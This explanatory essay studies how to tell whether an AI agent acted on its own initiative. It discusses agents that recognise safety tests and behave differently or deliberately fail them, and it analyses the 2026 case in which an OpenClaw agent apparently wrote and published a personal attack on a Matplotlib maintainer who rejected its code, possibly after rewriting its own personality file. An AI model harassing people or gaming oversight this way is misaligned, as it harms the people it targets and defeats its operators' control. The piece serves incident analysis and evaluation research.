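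A model can choose an update itself even if it learned to do so by imitation. But imitation and pursuit of a goal lead to different predictions when an update's apparent importance differs from its actual effect. The tester could add a package with an alarming name and a release note that sounds urgent but, read closely, describes no fix to anything the project uses. An agent that updates this package every time is probably responding to the alarming wording.

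Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The map included the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Observers can't get this evidence from the model's behaviour alone. They need access to its internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

### When the system recognises the test

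Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with other aims could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if that served those aims. The dependency agent might find signs of a test in the copied project, such as a registry with an unfamiliar address or a security notice about a library that doesn't exist. A script can detect a test too, if its author wrote a check for the test machine's name.

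An agent that shows initiative because it recognises a test has still done something that a plain script couldn't do. The test is therefore good evidence that a model is making choices, but poor evidence of what it chooses on ordinary nights. Testers can make the tests harder to recognise by using real packages and past notices and by scattering the tests among normal runs. They can then ask another model to pick out the test nights from the traces. If that model does no better than chance, the clues are probably faint, though the agent may notice some that the other model missed.

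The tester can also tell the agent about some of the tests. If the agent uses the mirror on nine of ten announced nights and on two of ten unannounced ones, the announcement is affecting its behaviour, and the unannounced rate is the better estimate for normal work. Real accidents provide another check. When a registry goes down or a publisher withdraws a faulty version, a project that keeps full traces can check what its agent did that night.

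## A disputed case: the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account that presented itself as an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code. The agent may have decided to do this by itself, or a person may have told it to. Outsiders have the account's activity times, its blog and an anonymous statement from its operator, but they don't have the agent's execution trace.

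The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, is an engineer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026). The account, crabby-rathbun, identified itself as an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun.

### From a change request to an attack

On 10 February, the account opened a change request on Matplotlib's GitHub page, proposing a faster equivalent for a function that combines arrays of numbers. Part of the request survives in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a calm, technical blog post dated the same day, describes how the agent first replaced the function in 52 places across 20 files, which broke the project's automatic tests, and then cut the change to nine places in four files. The agent's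 next step was to wait for a review.

Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh says he had found the speed-up, described the solution and measured the gain himself, which took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

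The account responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name. The post accused him of gatekeeping and of protecting his "little fiefdom", according to Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece*. The account also linked to the post in a comment on the closed request, which Willison (2026) quotes in *12th February 2026*: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

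Another post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists what the agent did after the closure. The agent looked up Shambaugh's record, found at least seven merged speed improvements, and wrote and published the attack. It then deleted and reposted its comment because the link was wrong. It complained that Matplotlib had merged Shambaugh's 25 per cent speed-up and closed the agent's 36 per cent one. But the 36 per cent figure came from the benchmark in the task description, which Shambaugh had written.

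The agent later apologized, writing that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair". Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the text of the apology. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length, the operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

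The objective was broad: "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them. Open PRs." (A PR, or pull request, is GitHub's name for a change request.) The operator told the agent to create and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and finding new projects. The operator also told it to blog often about its work and document its dealings with people on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages.

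The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and denied reading the post before it appeared. Between these denials, the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not". AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) has the same wording, but it reprints Shambaugh's page, so it can't confirm what the operator meant. The operator says the only reply to the agent's reports of criticism of its conduct was "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the statement includes a conditional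 apology ("If this 'experiment' personally harmed you") but no explanation of why the agent kept running for six more days.

If this account is accurate, some post about the closed request was likely, because the agent had standing instructions to blog about such things. But a calm report would also have met those instructions, so the attack was self-initiated even though the blogging wasn't. This would still be true if the operator had sent "respond how you want" a few minutes earlier, because that message would have triggered the run but the model would have chosen what to do.

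### Three explanations

Shambaugh considers three ways the attack could have come about and gives his odds for each:

- The agent wrote and published it without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it (75 per cent).
- The operator told the agent to write it, or saw it happening and approved it (20 per cent).
- There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a model by hand in a chat window (5 per cent).

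These odds are his judgement, not a calculation. They are more cautious than the summary of his first post, which states as fact that the agent acted autonomously. The AI Incident Database's title for the case includes "Allegedly". In a 9 March interview with Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh called the operator's claim to have been hands-off "very plausible, and more probable than not".

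The 20 per cent covers both the possibility that the operator ordered the attack and the possibility that the agent chose it while the operator watched and approved. Since the agent made the choice in the second case, Shambaugh's odds imply that the probability that the agent chose the attack is at least 75 per cent and could be somewhat higher.

### What each piece of evidence supports

| Evidence | Agent acted without direction | Operator directed the agent | Person posed as an agent |
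|---|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of continuous activity | Expected | Expected | Very unlikely |
| Long posts written very quickly | Expected | Expected | Unlikely by hand, easy with a chatbot |
| Two matching copies of the personality file | Expected | Expected | Possible, if the person invented the file |
| Operator's denial | Expected | Expected from someone avoiding blame | Possible |
| Apology, with the attack left online | Plausible | Plausible, but odd for someone who wanted a fight | Plausible |

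Shambaugh built the activity record from public GitHub data, with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

It is good evidence that software was running the account, but it says little about who chose the attack. Suppose that, before seeing the record, an investigator gives a 40 per cent chance to an undirected agent, 40 per cent to a directed one and 20 per cent to a person alone. An agent with scheduled reminders might well stay active for 59 hours, say with a probability of 0.5, whether or not the operator ordered one of its posts. For a person working alone, the probability might be 0.01. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching probability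 gives

undirected agent: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

directed agent: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

person alone: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002

Dividing each result by their sum, 0.402, gives about 0.5 per cent for a person alone and just under 50 per cent for each of the two kinds of agent. The numbers are invented, but the two kinds of agent come out equal whatever the starting figure for a person alone. The operator could have sent one sentence in the seventh hour without changing the public record. In the interview with Weiss, Shambaugh said that someone could have steered the agent part of the time, though not all of it.

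The record is also consistent with a mixed case that his list doesn't clearly cover, in which an agent ran the account but a person wrote this one post. A person could still have been working after eight hours, since that is an ordinary working day.

The speed of the writing makes that less likely. Shambaugh argues that the research and the consecutive posts of about 1,000 words came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. The posts also contain obvious factual errors of the kind language models make. The operator's statement, by contrast, has spelling mistakes, a wandering style and curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that a person wrote it in a word processor. A model probably wrote the attack, but it could have done so just as quickly if somebody had asked it to.

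The attack differs so much in tone from the agent's earlier posts that Évelyne, a reader who commented on Shambaugh's blog, doubts that the agent acted alone. She suspects that the operator was role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally. The tone did change, but the calm post of 10 February, *Two Hours of War* and the apology all have sections on what the agent learned and its next steps. This suggests that the same process wrote all three, but it doesn't rule out a prompt from the operator before the angry posts.

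The personality file, SOUL.md, appeared both in the operator's statement and in a post by the agent about its own configuration. The two copies match, except that the agent's lacks the last several lines. The match is only limited evidence that the file is genuine, because the operator could publish on the agent's blog and so could have supplied both copies. Shambaugh accepts that the file may be invented.

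The operator's testimony also does little to show whether the agent was directed, because an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it. The statement is a little more believable because it includes embarrassing admissions, such as having told the agent not to ask before responding. A comment by the agent partly supports the operator's account by placing the corrective guidance after the incident. But the agent also claimed in that comment to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against giving it much weight. The guidance quoted in the comment, including an instruction not to "waste tokens arguing", also differs from the single sentence the operator remembers, though there may have been more than one message.

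People have read the apology in opposite ways. Shambaugh thinks the apology and the lack of further attacks are inconsistent with trolling. Shambaugh also sees the failure to take the attack down as a sign that no operator was present. Financial Express took the apology as a sign that someone was monitoring the agent. Willison, writing on 12 February, couldn't tell whether the owner was paying attention.

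Either the operator's request to be more professional or the criticism on GitHub could have prompted the apology. The apology's web address contains the date 11 February, the day before Shambaugh's first post, so the wider publicity probably didn't cause it. Because the time of the operator's message is unknown, the apology is at most weak evidence for either explanation.

There was also a possible financial motive. Someone created a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN an hour or two after the story began to spread on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists probably created it, and he points out that nobody had much reason to expect the attack to become famous.

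Shambaugh cites the Moltbook timing study's estimate of 54 per cent human activity as evidence that a person may have posed as an agent, but that estimate rests on irregular posting at a different site. Given the 59 hours, even a 5 per cent chance that the account had no agent seems high. He considers an undirected agent almost four times as likely as a directed one, but on weaker evidence, mainly the operator's word, the apology and the lack of an obvious motive.

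### Who wrote the personality file

If no one directed the agent to attack, Shambaugh sees two possible explanations for its combative personality file. Either the operator wrote the file more or less as published, or the agent gradually rewrote it.

OpenClaw's default file includes the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." In MJ Rathbun's published version, the agent is instead "important" and "a scientific programming God". The default advice to have opinions has become "Have strong opinions", and another entry is an instruction not to stand down or let "humans or AI" bully the agent. The file also includes the rule "Don't be an asshole", which the agent either disregarded or didn't think it was breaking.

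Some lines look like a person wrote them. "Your a scientific programming God!" has a grammatical error, and the line about free speech misspells "amendment". But the default file invites the agent to update it, many of the other lines resemble AI writing, and the operator says the agent spent time on Moltbook early on. The operator also claims not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down first appeared or changed. The misspelling is some reason to doubt that the agent wrote the free speech line, although the agent could have copied it from somewhere.

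Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines of the file and the agent added and edited others. Whoever wrote it, the file only made an attack more likely. It contained no instruction to research a maintainer or publish anything about him, so the model would still have made that choice.

### Records that could settle the question

The most useful record would be every message the operator and the agent exchanged after the request was closed and before the attack was published. An order to retaliate would show that the operator directed the attack. If the history is complete and contains nothing beyond "respond how you want", the agent chose the attack.

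A dated history of SOUL.md, listing the account that made each change, would show who wrote the combative lines. Shambaugh asked for this history before the operator came forward, but the operator's statement gave only one version. A full trace would also show what was in the model's context before it wrote the attack, and whether its reasoning included a milder response.

The operator could edit any of these files before releasing them, so copies held by others would be better evidence. The companies whose models the agent used may have kept some of its requests, but the operator switched between these companies, so an investigator might need records from several. Shambaugh told Weiss that identifying the operator could take two subpoenas, one to GitHub for an email address and one to the email provider.

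Months later, on 14 November 2026, Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's first post while asking for examples of AI agents used for harassment, but added no new evidence about who had directed the agent in this case.

### Choosing the attack and answering for it

Even if the model chose the attack, the operator gave it a public blog, told it to respond without asking, and left it running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh says that if the operator wrote the personality file, the attack was a predictable result of negligence or apathy. If the agent rewrote the file, the operator had less influence on its wording but still chose not to supervise an agent that could change its own instructions. Shambaugh told Weiss that safeguards are necessary at every level, including at the companies that train the models and among the developers of software such as OpenClaw, but he had no firm answer on who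 should be responsible.

He thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters to safety researchers but changes little for victims, because targeted harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace whether an operator orders it or an agent starts it. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. The post damaged his reputation among those readers regardless of who had chosen to publish it. He later told Weiss that he didn't consider the post libellous, although he had called it defamatory on his own blog.

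A commenter on his blog, ag, objected that it matters a great deal whether a person meant to punish him, because blurring the difference lets people pass off deliberate abuse as a software error. The difference also affects prevention. Requiring the operator's approval for every post would have given the operator a chance to stop this one if the agent acted without direction, but an operator who ordered the attack would have approved it.
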